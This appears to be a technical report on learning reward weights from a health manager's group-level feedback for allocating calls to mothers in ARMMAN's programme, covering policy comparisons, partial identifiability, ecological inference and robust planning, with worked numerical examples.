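A manager who can't say exactly what should change may still recognise the better of two results. The planner could simulate the next ten weeks under two policies, chart how much each group of mothers listens, and let the manager choose the better outcome. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) introduces this as "policy comparison" feedback, in which an expert states a preference between the behaviour of two other agents. WHIRL already shows the manager two forecasts, but it learns nothing from a rejection. Learning from the manager's choice directly would remove the need to construct a demonstration.

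### From a preference to a probability

Most comparisons in reward learning involve single histories, where a history is one record of states and actions. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use the standard Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that someone prefers history A to history B as

exp(βG_A) / (exp(βG_A) + exp(βG_B))

where G is the total reward of a history and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. A policy can produce many histories, so its value is the expected return J, the average of G over all of them. With J in place of G, the formula becomes

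P(policy A preferred to policy B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(J_A − J_B)))

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) also ranks distributions of histories by expected return, but without the noise. In its example, a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 9 − 5 = 4, so it ranks above a parked car.

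If the car crashed one time in five, its expected return would be 8 − 10 = −2, and parking would be better. But someone who compared each drive separately with parking would still prefer the drive four times out of five. Those answers mainly show that a safe drive is better than parking and a crash is worse. Comparing the whole distributions also shows how bad a crash is relative to a safe drive. Similarly, a manager who compares group totals shows how much listening in one group they would give up for more in another.

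### One comparison with two group weights

Suppose an extra week of listening is worth w_L for a low-risk mother and w_H for a high-risk one. Only the ratio matters, so the two weights can add up to 1. The planner simulates three policies:

| Policy | Extra weeks of listening, low-risk | Extra weeks of listening, high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 40 |
| C | 10 | 50 |

If the manager prefers B to A, then 30w_L + 40w_H is greater than 60w_L + 20w_H. This simplifies to w_H > 1.5w_L, so this one answer puts w_H above 0.6 and rules out three fifths of its possible values. If the manager also prefers B to C, w_H is less than twice w_L, or below about 0.67. A directive to "move calls to high-risk mothers" would not have shown that w_H is between 1.5 and 2 times w_L.

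Real answers are noisy, so they make some weights less likely without ruling them out. With β = 0.2, a manager whose w_H is 0.7 chooses B over A 73% of the time, and one whose w_H is 0.5 chooses B 27% of the time. The answer "B" therefore multiplies the odds of 0.7 over 0.5 by 2.7.

A manager who prefers B's totals to A's reveals something about their values, even if the forecast is inaccurate and the planner could never deliver those totals. This works only if the charts show results, because a manager who sees only calls has to guess what the calls achieve, and a wrong guess distorts the weights.

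It can also be unclear why the manager preferred a policy. Policy B might give Marathi speakers more calls as well, and the manager may have chosen it for that reason. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly notes that credit is harder to assign with full histories than with short segments. The planner could offer pairs that differ in only one respect, or the learner could work with a few totals for each policy. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) takes the second approach for single histories, describing each as a sum of reward features instead of a list of events. For the calling programme, the features would be each group's weeks of listening.

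Comparisons can also test a reward that came from another method. Muslimani and colleagues measure how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without ties, the score is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. If WHIRL's reward agreed with the manager on eight pairs of forecasts out of ten, it would score 0.6. In a study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners picked a reward that produced good behaviour 41% more often when they had access to this score. The study used a small artificial task, and the participants chose rewards on an expert's behalf.

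### Groups of robot histories

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare groups of histories directly. A simulated robot searches a house for an object, and its reward is a weighted sum of five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. The researchers trained one policy that takes the weights as input, so the robot can follow new weights without retraining.

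In each round, the program picks two different sets of weights and generates a group of runs from each. The user says which group better suits a scenario, such as finding an object at night without waking a child. Each answer adds an inequality that rules out some of the possible weights, as in the example with policies A and B. After the last round, the program picks the remaining set of weights that makes the user's answers most probable.

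Differences are easier to see between groups than between single runs because chance variation averages out. Suppose a robot takes 50 seconds on average with one set of weights and 60 with another, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. If the times follow a normal distribution, a single run with the faster setting is faster than one with the slower setting only 64% of the time. With groups of five runs, the faster setting has the better average 79% of the time, and with groups of 25, 96% of the time. A chart covering thousands of mothers averages out even more variation.

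Hwang and colleagues also prove a limit on errors. They count a group as preferred only if it wins more than a set share of the matched pairs. If the share is two thirds, five pairs are enough to keep the chance of choosing the wrong group below 5%. In the hardest case the proof allows, the right group wins each pair about two times in three. The wrong group then wins at least four of the five pairs 4.5% of the time, and the right group does so 46% of the time. About half the time neither group wins enough pairs, so the user may get no answer, even though the chance of a wrong one is small.

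The researchers used cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions, to compare the estimated weights with weights that experts had set. For the last column below, people judged whether runs with the weights estimated for a scenario suited it better than runs made for another scenario.

| Feedback | Answers | Runs watched | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
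| Single pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| Single pairs | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | not reported |

The paper describes group comparison as 17.8% more effective, which is the relative increase from 55.2% to 65.0%. The gain is about ten percentage points, on a measure where guessing would score 50%. Users watched 100 runs in each of the first three rows, so grouping reduced the number of answers they gave but not the time they spent watching.

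The similarity scores probably exaggerate the benefit of grouping, because the method for single pairs did worse than guessing equal weights. In several of the paper's example scenarios, one objective has a weight of 0.6 and the other four have 0.1 each. Equal weights would score 0.71 against those, about twice the method's 0.358 in the table. The paper also reports how concentrated the estimated weights were, and every estimate from single pairs scored 0.800, the value of the usual Gini index when all the weight is on one of five objectives. The learner had apparently put all the weight on one objective, often the wrong one, which suggests a problem with how it fitted the answers as well as with what users could see.

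Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let users choose the groups. Their interface arranges robot behaviours by similarity in a tree of clusters, and the user selects two clusters to compare. In simulations of six robotics tasks, the resulting policies earned 69% more reward than those trained on single pairs. In an evaluation with experts, the interface collected 87% more preferences.

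Counting preferences can overstate how much the learner has found out. Kompatscher and colleagues describe an earlier tool, CLRVis, that turns one comparison between groups of m and n items into m × n pairwise preferences. Suppose one group contains runs worth 10 and 0, and the other contains two runs worth 4. An expert might prefer the first group because its average is higher, but expanding that preference into pairs would wrongly teach the learner that the run worth 0 is better than both runs worth 4. Similarly, a manager can prefer policy B overall without thinking that every mother is better off under it, so the formula with expected returns suits the calling programme better.

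### Inferring weights from past allocations

An organisation's past decisions about who gets help may reveal its priorities without it having to answer any questions. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) infer such priorities from PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households. They had the programme's ranking of 7,767 households and data from a staggered rollout across 506 villages. Because the villages that joined first were chosen at random, the researchers could estimate how much the cash helped different kinds of household.

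A high place in the ranking can mean that a household benefits a lot or that the policy favours it. The model separates the two by writing the value of helping a household as

welfare weight × (1 + Σ outcome weight × effect on that outcome)

where the 1 stands for the value of giving the cash regardless of its effects. The welfare weight depends on income, household size, education, age and whether the household is indigenous. The outcomes are consumption, children's sick days and missed school days. The likelihood treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the policy repeatedly picks the next household from those that remain. With only two households left, this is the Bradley–Terry model again.

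The method can separate benefit from favour only if some characteristic changes how much a household benefits but not how much the policy favours it. Otherwise, favouritism alone could explain any ranking. Björkegren and colleagues use details of household composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If two households differ only in these details and the one that benefits more ranks higher, the ranking reflects the benefit.

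PROGRESA's ranking alone seemed to value helping an indigenous household about 1.8 times as much as helping a similar non-indigenous one. But indigenous households also gained more from the cash, and accounting for this lowered the ratio to 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 0.96. The policy still favoured poorer, larger and less educated households. The conclusion that it disfavoured indigenous households is less secure than the fall from 1.8, because the ratio rises slightly above 1 when consumption is valued in pesos instead of on a logarithmic scale.

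These weights need not be anyone's actual values. PROGRESA's score came from a formula for predicting which households were poor, so its designers did not have to weigh one group's benefit against another's. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may also have had different beliefs about the effects. They therefore suggest using the method to check a policy before adopting it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) call this a value audit in *The hidden values in government policy decisions*. They compared the results with a 2023 survey of Mexican residents, who did favour indigenous households, though only slightly.

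The Mumbai record would be a poor source for this method because a planner with the default reward chose the calls, so an accurate analysis would recover equal weights for everyone. ARMMAN would need lists that its staff had chosen themselves and reliable estimates of what each call achieves. A manager could still draft a rule such as "call mothers with three risk points first" and ask what multiplier it implies.

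The model also suggests a way to repair WHIRL. It bases PROGRESA's welfare weights on a few characteristics that many households share, and treats whatever those characteristics can't explain as error. If WHIRL learned one weight per risk group instead of separate rewards for each mother, it could not value one high-risk mother more than another just because a call helps her less, and it would treat most of the random editing as noise.

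PROGRESA also shows why a manager who compares outcomes needs to see them by group. The researchers worked out the ranking that the residents' preferences would produce. It gave indigenous households much higher priority than the actual ranking did, but average consumption under it was only 1.4% higher, so a manager who saw only the overall averages could hardly have told the two policies apart.

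### Effort, understanding and information

| | Group directive | Comparison of outcomes | Past allocations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's effort | One instruction after looking at charts | One choice for each pair of forecasts | None now, but someone has to measure the effects of help |
| What the expert must understand | Which way the calls should move | How to weigh one group's gain against another's loss | What help achieved for different people, at the time of the decision |
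| What the learner gets | A direction without an amount | A limit on the ratio between weights | Many choices at once, including mistakes |

In the example with two weights, a directive to move calls away from the default policy shows only that w_H is above 0.5. A comparison also gives a yes-or-no answer, but the planner can choose each new pair of policies to split the remaining range in half. Seven answers without errors would narrow w_H to a range of less than 0.01. If the manager picked the better policy only three times out of four, each answer would give at most 0.19 bits of information instead of 1, and the same precision would take at least 37 answers. With more groups, the planner would need even more answers.

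The comparisons also get harder as the range narrows, because the manager must choose between policies that seem almost equally good. By then the exact weight may matter little, since many nearby weights produce the same call list. It would therefore make sense to start with a directive, which is easy to give, and then use a few comparisons to set the amount.

### Combining the evidence

Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, treat every kind of feedback as evidence about one hidden reward function. Each kind has a likelihood, which is the probability that a person with a given reward would respond in that way. The learner multiplies these likelihoods by a starting probability for each reward:

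P(reward | all feedback) ∝ P(reward) × P(comparisons | reward) × P(demonstrations | reward) × …

Nobody has to decide by hand how many comparisons equal one demonstration, but the result still depends on assumptions about how noisy each kind of feedback is. Exact calculation is too slow for large problems, so MAVRL trains a neural network to estimate the reward and its uncertainty.

Baur and colleagues tested the system with four kinds of simulated feedback: demonstrations, pairwise comparisons, ratings, and stops, in which a supervisor halts the agent. On a scale where 100 is close to optimal, the system scored between 93.5 and 100 in six environments when it used all four. More kinds of feedback did not always help. In a simulated moon landing, the system scored 115.7 with demonstrations alone and 93.5 with all four. When the total amount of feedback was fixed, a single informative kind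 often did better than a mixture in the grid worlds.

The formula with expected returns gives group comparisons a likelihood, so they fit the framework even though they were not among the four kinds. A ranking of past allocations also has a likelihood. A directive could be treated as a comparison in which the manager prefers a policy with somewhat more calls to high-risk mothers over the current policy. With only two group weights, the learner could try every ratio on a fine grid and wouldn't need a neural network.

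Metz and colleagues tested judgements about types of situation instead of particular histories, which are closer to directives. These judgements gave some of the best results among six kinds of simulated feedback. But the simulated expert scored up to 10,000 clusters of similar situations using their true average rewards, which is far more than a manager could provide.

Adding WHIRL's constructed demonstrations to the mixture would be risky. When Baur and colleagues made the comparisons, ratings or stops noisier than the model assumed, the full mixture kept at least 90% of its performance in two grid worlds. With unexpectedly noisy demonstrations, it kept only 38% in one and 50% in the other. Expressing a directive as a comparison avoids this problem because no program has to invent the individual calls.

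Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that each piece of feedback is independent once the reward is known. If a misleading chart prompted both the manager's directive and their later comparisons, the learner would count the same mistake several times and become too confident in the wrong weights.

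## How far does group-level feedback pin down the reward?

Even a manager who never makes a mistake tells the learner very little about the reward. A request for more calls to high-risk mothers rules out some reward functions, but many others would still lead to a plan that satisfies it. The reward functions consistent with the feedback make up the feasible set. If the set contains more than one, the feedback isn't enough to determine which one is right, and the reward is only partially identifiable. The learner still has to return a reward, so it must choose from the set on some basis other than the expert's judgement.

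### Why more data may not help

If two rewards produce exactly the same expert behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. Ng and Russell's reward of zero is the extreme case, because it fits any behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible for several kinds of feedback, given an unlimited supply of each.

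Some of the remaining rewards look like quite different views of what matters. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward to

new reward = old reward + γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 for listening and 0 for not listening. The new reward adds 0.9 when a mother starts listening, subtracts 0.1 for each week she continues, and subtracts 1 when she stops. Over the whole future these extra terms cancel, except for −Φ of the state she started in, which no policy can affect. The planner therefore makes the same calls as before, even though the new reward seems to put a special value on change. WHIRL can't return such a reward, because its rewards depend only on the current state. This restriction removes some ambiguity before the manager gives any feedback.

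Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the use. Let f(R) be the feedback that a reward R would produce and g(R) the plan that someone wants to compute from it. According to Skalse and colleagues, the feedback is sufficient if, for any two rewards,

f(R′) = f(R) implies g(R′) = g(R)

Feedback is sufficient for planning if all the rewards it can't distinguish lead to the same plan. In a single environment that doesn't change, most of the kinds of feedback studied meet this condition when the aim is an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons of single histories do not, because they show only how the histories rank, not how much better one is than another.

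An expert's mistakes can reveal the size of reward differences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1, an expert who prefers A to B 73% of the time must see a gap of 1 between them, and one who prefers it 88% of the time must see a gap of 2. This works only if real mistakes follow the formula closely and there are enough repetitions to measure the percentages. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same kind of model and notes that it mainly describes learning in the limit of infinite data. Ten weeks of calls and one directive are consistent with far more reward functions than unlimited data would be.

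### One comparison is one cut

A policy's value is a weighted sum: how often the policy produces each situation, multiplied by the reward for that situation. If each mother's listening has its own worth, and discounting is left aside, then in the calling programme

value of a policy = Σ (weeks mother i listens) × (worth of a week of her listening)

This sum is linear in the worths, with no squares or products of them. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli use this linearity in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* to describe what a comparison of two policies reveals.

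Take one low-risk mother, L1, and two high-risk mothers, H1 and H2. Under policy A they listen for 10, 4 and 4 weeks, and under policy B for 6, 8 and 5. If the manager prefers B, the four weeks that L1 loses must be worth no more than the four that H1 gains and the one that H2 gains:

4 × worth of H1 + worth of H2 ≥ 4 × worth of L1

If we set L1's value at 1, the manager may value H1 at 1 and H2 at 0, or H1 at 0 and H2 at 4, or both at 10. So a manager who prefers B may still place no value on one of the two high-risk mothers.

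Here, each reward is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per mother. The points where the two sides of the inequality are equal form a plane through the origin, and the manager's answer restricts the reward to one side of it. With 2,127 mothers, the space has 2,127 dimensions, but each answer still makes only one cut. After 100 comparisons, there would still be at least 2,027 independent ways to change the worths without changing any of the 100 choices.

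### How large should the multiplier be?

If the manager treats everyone in a risk group alike, most of those dimensions disappear and only one number is unknown, the factor x by which a high-risk mother's engagement is worth more than a low-risk mother's. A directive can still be consistent with a wide range of values for x.

Suppose that under the default reward the low-risk mothers L1 and L2 have indices of 0.6 and 0.5, and the high-risk mothers H1 and H2 have indices of 0.4 and 0.1. The two available calls go to the low-risk mothers. Multiplying the high-risk mothers' rewards by x also multiplies their indices by x, so H1 has 0.4x and H2 has 0.1x.

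| Multiplier x | Who gets the two calls |
|---|---|
| Below 1.25 | L1 and L2 |
| Between 1.25 and 6 | L1 and H1 |
| Above 6 | H1 and H2 |

If the manager's directive is to move both calls, any multiplier above 6 satisfies it. Multipliers of 7 and 70, for example, produce the same calls.

Fitting doesn't determine the multiplier either. With soft selection at ε = 0.01, a multiplier of 7 already gives the desired calls a probability of about 99.99%. Larger values can barely improve the fit, so the final value depends mostly on where the search began.

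The directive sets a minimum for x but no maximum. Further weeks in which the editing program moves every available call can raise the minimum, but they can't set a maximum. For that, the learner needs a case in which the manager would leave a call with a low-risk mother. A cap on the number of calls moved provides such a case. If the manager wants exactly one of the two calls to move, x must be between 1.25 and 6. Jain and colleagues tried a directive that moved no more than 30 calls a week to high-risk mothers, and calls to those mothers rose by 18%. They didn't report which range of rewards would have produced this result.

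We can add a third high-risk mother, H3, whose default index is 0.05, and a third call. At x = 7 her index is 0.35, below L1's 0.6, so L1 gets the third call. At x = 70 her index is 3.5, so she gets it. The two rewards fitted the manager's directive equally well, but they now lead to different choices for the third call, and the directive doesn't determine which choice is right.

### Counting the unknowns

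WHIRL fits a separate reward for each of the 2,127 mothers instead of one multiplier. Scaling all the rewards by the same positive factor doesn't change a strict ranking, which leaves 2,126 independent ratios. One compares the two risk groups, 596 compare the 597 high-risk mothers with one another, and 1,529 compare the 1,530 low-risk mothers with one another.

The directive is only about the ratio between the groups. The other 2,125 come from the old planner's remaining choices, the editing program's random moves, and how the search starts and stops.

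Random moves can have a lasting effect. Suppose two high-risk mothers are alike, but one happens to receive two calls in an edited ten-week record and the other only one. With ε = 0.01, the best-fitting index is about 0.004 higher for the mother with two calls, which is enough to give her a 20% chance of a call each week instead of 10%. The frequencies in a constructed demonstration come from a random-number generator, so we can't use them to infer how far apart the indices should be, as we might with a real expert's mistakes.

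The size of the fitted rewards also depends partly on the search. WHIRL starts every reward at zero, and Jain and colleagues adjust the rewards with Adam, a standard optimiser whose steps typically change each number by no more than about the learning rate, which they set to 0.01. If the Mumbai run used the same settings and stopped after 30 rounds, no reward could have moved much further than 0.3 from zero. A larger value might have fitted just as well, but the search would have stopped before reaching it.

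Adam's first step is the same size for every reward with a nonzero gradient. With a single edited record, the reward for listening would fall by 0.01 both for a low-risk mother without calls and for a high-risk mother who happened to receive none. The learner isn't given the risk groups, so later rounds could separate the two mothers only through differences in their states and responses.

A reward built from shared features has far fewer unknowns. Jain and colleagues had 13 features for each mother, so one weight per feature would leave 12 ratios to learn from 21,270 recorded decisions. A new mother's reward could also be computed from the same weights as soon as she registered.

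The drawback of shared weights is that two mothers with the same features always get the same worth, even if a health worker knows that one of them has just lost the relative who looked after her. A programme could keep the shared weights and let health workers request exceptions for individual mothers, which would at least show which differences in worth came from a health worker rather than the weights.

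Using features also adds assumptions. Suppose engagement is worth 1 plus some amount for each risk point. Engaging a mother with one point is then worth more than engaging a mother with none, although the directive put both in the group that should lose calls. The manager may well want this difference, but it comes from the formula. Lazzati and Metelli describe the general trade-off, in which a more restrictive model shrinks the feasible set, and with it the measurable uncertainty, but adds an error of unknown size if the restriction is wrong.

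### What group totals hide

Statisticians have a long history of trouble with conclusions about individuals drawn from totals. The standard warning comes from the sociologist W. S. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, published in 1950. He used the 1930 United States census to compare illiteracy with race and with country of birth, first person by person and then using only the percentages for whole areas. The correlations, on a scale from −1 to 1, were very different:

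| Correlation of illiteracy with | Individuals | 48 states | Nine large regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being born abroad | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The area-level data even gave the wrong direction for the link between being born abroad and being illiterate. About 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country, yet areas with more immigrants had less illiteracy. Presumably many immigrants had settled in places where most other people could read.

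Robinson explains that totals don't determine the numbers inside a table. In New England, 76,000 of the 6,702,000 people aged ten or over were Black, and 244,000 people were illiterate. From these totals alone, the number of Black people who were illiterate could be anything from 0 to 76,000. The true number was 4,000, or about 5%. For white people, the same totals limit the illiteracy rate to between 2.5% and 3.7%. So totals can be useless for a small group even when they are quite informative about a large one.

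The manager's charts have the same weakness. If they show that 30 of a week's 71 calls went to high-risk mothers and 40 to Marathi speakers, anywhere from 0 to 30 calls could have gone to high-risk Marathi speakers. ARMMAN records every call, so the program could easily fill this gap by charting the overlap between groups. The same gap in the manager's judgements is harder to fill, because nobody has a record of how much the manager values each mother. If the manager values high-risk mothers at 2 on average, that could mean 2 for every mother, or 4 for half of them and 0 for the rest.

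Trying to recover averages within groups from totals of this kind is called ecological inference. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2025), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, explain why it needs assumptions. Each area adds one equation, in which the overall average is the sum of each group's share times its own average, but it also adds a new unknown for every group. A common solution is to assume that a group's average is unrelated to the make-up of the area. Without further information about the areas, that would mean white voters in Seattle have the same preferences as those in a heavily Republican rural county. Giving all 597 high-risk mothers the same worth is a similar simplification.

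Reward learning has an advantage over election studies here, because the manager's values should stay the same from one comparison to the next, whereas each new area in an election study has voters with their own preferences. More comparisons therefore add information without adding unknowns, as long as they divide the mothers in different ways. Repeatedly comparing the same two risk groups won't show how the manager values Marathi speakers within them.

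Milder assumptions can help too. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, assume only that certain differences run in the same direction. They used American county data to compare Covid-19 vaccination among Democrats and Republicans. They assumed that if Republicans were less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, people of either party would also be less likely to be vaccinated in more Republican counties. This narrowed the possible range for the gap between the parties by about 67%. The estimated rates were 61–81% for Democrats and 33–56% for Republicans, so the ranges no longer overlapped. But assumptions about direction narrowed the ranges only slightly in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model* (2024).

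A manager at ARMMAN might accept that a high-risk mother's listening is never worth less than a low-risk mother's. In the example with policies A and B, this rules out the reward that gives H1 no value. But it also makes the comparison useless, because if H1 and H2 are each worth at least as much as L1, B's five extra weeks for them must outweigh the four weeks L1 loses, and the manager's preference for B follows. The program should therefore ask about such assumptions before choosing its comparisons.

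### What can the ambiguity cost?

A large feasible set need not lead to large losses. Skalse and colleagues ask whether all the rewards in it give the same answer, so one slightly different reward is enough to fail their test. Lazzati and Metelli measure how bad the difference can get. For each possible plan, they find the reward in the feasible set under which that plan would lose the most compared with the best plan. They then choose the plan whose largest loss is smallest:

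uninformativeness = min over plans of (max over feasible rewards of the loss)

The plan that achieves this minimum is the robust choice. The minimum measures how poorly the feedback serves the purpose, and it is zero if a single plan is best under every feasible reward.

In the example with five mothers and three calls, we can treat each index as the benefit of a call and scale the worths of the two groups to add up to 1. A high-risk mother's engagement is then worth w, and a low-risk mother's is worth 1 − w. The directive to move both of the original calls requires a multiplier above 6, which puts w between 0.857 and 1. H1 and H2 get calls for any w in this range. The third call is worth 0.6 × (1 − w) if it goes to L1 and 0.05 × w if it goes to H3.

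| Who gets the third call | Loss if w = 0.857 | Loss if w = 1 | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| H3 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.043 |
| H3 with a 54% chance, otherwise L1 | 0.023 | 0.023 | **0.023** |

The robust choice is a lottery, and its largest loss is 0.023. All three calls together are worth a little over 0.5, so the manager would lose less than 5% of the benefit on average. Whether the multiplier is 7, 70 or 7,000, the plan would be nearly as good as one made with full knowledge. The calls to H1 and H2 provide most of the benefit, and all the feasible rewards agree on them.

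The robust choice can also be a plan that is not optimal under any feasible reward. In a small example by Lazzati and Metelli, two rewards remain possible. One gives three actions values of 1, 0 and 0.5, and the other gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. A learner that plans with only one of these rewards takes the action worth 1 under it, and loses 1 if the other reward is the true one. Taking the third action loses 0.5 whichever reward is true. Most existing methods pick one feasible reward and plan as if it were true, so they would miss the third action.

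Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies the idea to a narrower problem, which is to estimate how strongly an expert would prefer one policy to another. It has three steps:

1. From recorded runs, it estimates how often each policy visits each situation.
2. It searches the feasible set for the rewards that give the smallest and the largest difference in value between the two policies. The search alternates between small changes to the reward and changes to the penalties for contradicting the feedback.
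3. It returns the midpoint of the two differences as its estimate, and half the distance between them as the largest possible error.

The search is manageable because each comparison of policies puts a linear constraint on the reward, and demonstrations also leave a convex set of possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the data and computation needed grow only polynomially with the number of states, but a restless bandit has so many joint states that this guarantee helps little. If only a few group weights are unknown, however, each policy can be summarised by a few group totals, and ordinary optimisation software could find both extremes at once.

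One test of Rob-ReL used a small simulated road with three lanes and three kinds of object. An imaginary person, Alice, valued the objects at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The algorithm had to estimate how much she would prefer always steering right to always steering left. The true answer was 0.39. It received six pieces of feedback consistent with her values: one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of single histories. The possible answers still ranged from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

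So six pieces of feedback about three unknown numbers did not settle which policy Alice preferred. This result somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the researchers generated the feedback at random and made some of it weak. For example, the demonstration only had to come within 1 of the best possible total over five steps. Well-chosen questions should do better. But in other ways the result understates the difficulty, because there were far fewer unknowns than in WHIRL and the answers contained no mistakes.

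The robust approach has two weaknesses. In the example with three calls, it guards against w = 1, which would mean that low-risk mothers' listening has no value. Few managers believe that, so a sensible upper limit on w would give a better plan. A wrong answer from the manager is more dangerous, because it can remove the true reward from the feasible set, and the actual loss may then exceed the calculated maximum.

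### When is a loosely determined reward harmless?

A reward that the feedback only loosely determines does no harm as long as the planner faces the decisions that the feedback covered. The multipliers 7 and 70 show how far the situation can change before they part ways:

| Situation | Calls with x = 7 | Calls with x = 70 |
|---|---|---|
| The original four mothers and two calls | H1, H2 | H1, H2 |
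| A third call | H1, H2, L1 | H1, H2, L1 |
| H3 joins | H1, H2 | H1, H2 |
| H3 joins and there is a third call | H1, H2, L1 | **H1, H2, H3** |
| H2 responds half as much to a call | H1, L1 | **H1, H2** |

A larger budget and a new mother make a difference only in combination, so a programme that tested these two changes one at a time would miss the problem. A change in how one mother responds also makes a difference, even with the same people and budget.

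Skalse and colleagues prove a more drastic result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the transition probabilities have changed, the learned reward can take any average value. Suppose a mother who gets no call has a 0.4 chance of listening next week. A reward of 1 if she listens and 0 if she doesn't averages 0.4. So does the absurd reward of −0.5 if she listens and 1 if she doesn't, because 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0.4. The planner acts on averages, so we can't distinguish the two rewards from any expert behaviour in this environment. But if her chance of listening rises to 0.7, the sensible reward averages 0.7 and the absurd one −0.05.

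WHIRL avoids this particular problem because its rewards depend only on the current state. Its intended use is also fairly safe, since Jain and colleagues mean to apply the new rewards to the same mothers, presumably with the same 71 weekly calls.

Even so, the decisions will change over time. A mother's index changes when she starts or stops listening, and this change of state can alter it as much as a change in how she responds. ARMMAN may also re-estimate the transition probabilities as new data come in, which would shift many indices at once. The program could simulate the coming weeks with several rewards from the feasible set, say multipliers of 7, 20 and 70, and compare the call lists. It doesn't matter which reward is right if the lists are nearly the same, but if they differ, it's worth asking the experts about the difference.

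### Which questions would narrow the set most?

The best question is the one that reduces the potential loss the most, which may not be the one that rules out the most reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli propose choosing the question whose least helpful answer reduces the uninformativeness the most.

In the example with three calls, L1 and H3 are equally good choices at a multiplier of 12, so the program could ask which of them should get the last call. Either answer eliminates the loss of 0.023, even though it only narrows x to between 6 and 12 or to above 12. A comparison that tested whether x is above 30 would be much less useful. If the answer were no, L1 and H3 would both remain possible choices, and the largest loss would fall only to 0.017. With thousands of mothers, the program could ask about the groups on either side of the cut-off, for example whether the last ten calls should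 go to low-risk mothers who respond well or to high-risk mothers who respond poorly.

A question about the order within a group would reduce the number of unknowns the most. The program could ask the manager whether calls to high-risk mothers should go first to those who respond most, or every high-risk mother should have the same chance. If the manager chooses to put those who respond most first in both risk groups, everyone in a group can have the same worth, leaving one unknown ratio instead of 2,126. If the manager prefers equal chances, a lottery can provide them without thousands of individual rewards.

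A manager who has asked for more calls to high-risk mothers could also look at simulated plans with 20, 40 and 60 of these calls and say which plans include too many. The answer would set a maximum for the multiplier, which the original request did not.

Finally, the program can vary the situation as well as the policies. Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of feedback leave similar uncertainty about the reward when they all come from one environment, so adding another kind may not help much. Feedback from several environments can remove more of that uncertainty. The program could ask how the manager would divide 40 calls a week, or 150, since a simulation can use any budget. Answers about budgets that ARMMAN has never had may be less reliable, so it makes sense to begin with changes that ARMMAN expects, such as losing a few callers or enrolling a new group of mothers.

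## Which assumptions must hold, and has any of this been tested in the field?

ARMMAN and its research partners have tested the planner on real mothers in three large trials, always with the goal of increasing overall listening. Nobody appears to have published a field test of a reward learned from group feedback. Learning such a reward also depends on several assumptions about the mothers, the records and the manager. A simulation can't test most of these assumptions because it is built on them.

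### What does a call achieve?

WHIRL treats the transition probabilities as known. The probabilities without a call are fairly easy to estimate, since most mothers get no call in most weeks, but those with a call are much harder. Wang and colleagues worked with records of 7,668 mothers, of whom only 20% got a call in seven weeks. Shah, Suggala and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Public Health Intervention Planning Using Decomposition-Based Decision-Focused Learning* that large health programmes typically have too little data to model each person in detail, especially how they respond to help.

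Researchers fill the gap by pooling data from similar participants. Mate and colleagues grouped 4,238 earlier participants into their 40 clusters by how the mothers behaved without calls, because data on calls were often missing. Two mothers who behave alike without calls may respond quite differently to a call, but the clustering assigns them the same response. A few clusters still lacked data on calls, so the researchers used a rule of thumb to estimate the missing values.

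The Mumbai record contains 710 calls. Even if these were spread evenly across the 40 clusters and two states, each probability would be estimated from only about nine calls. Such an estimate is typically off by about 0.16, which is as large as many of the effects being studied.

Shah and colleagues combine each mother's own record with the average for everyone:

estimated chance = (5 × average chance + times she moved to that state) / (5 + times observed)

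where the counts cover only weeks with the same starting state and the same action. Suppose mothers who get a call listen the next week with an average chance of 0.6. A mother who got one call and then listened has an estimate of 4/6, or 0.67. If she didn't listen, it is 3/6, or 0.5. If she never got a call, it is exactly 0.6, so her supposedly individual response is just the average.

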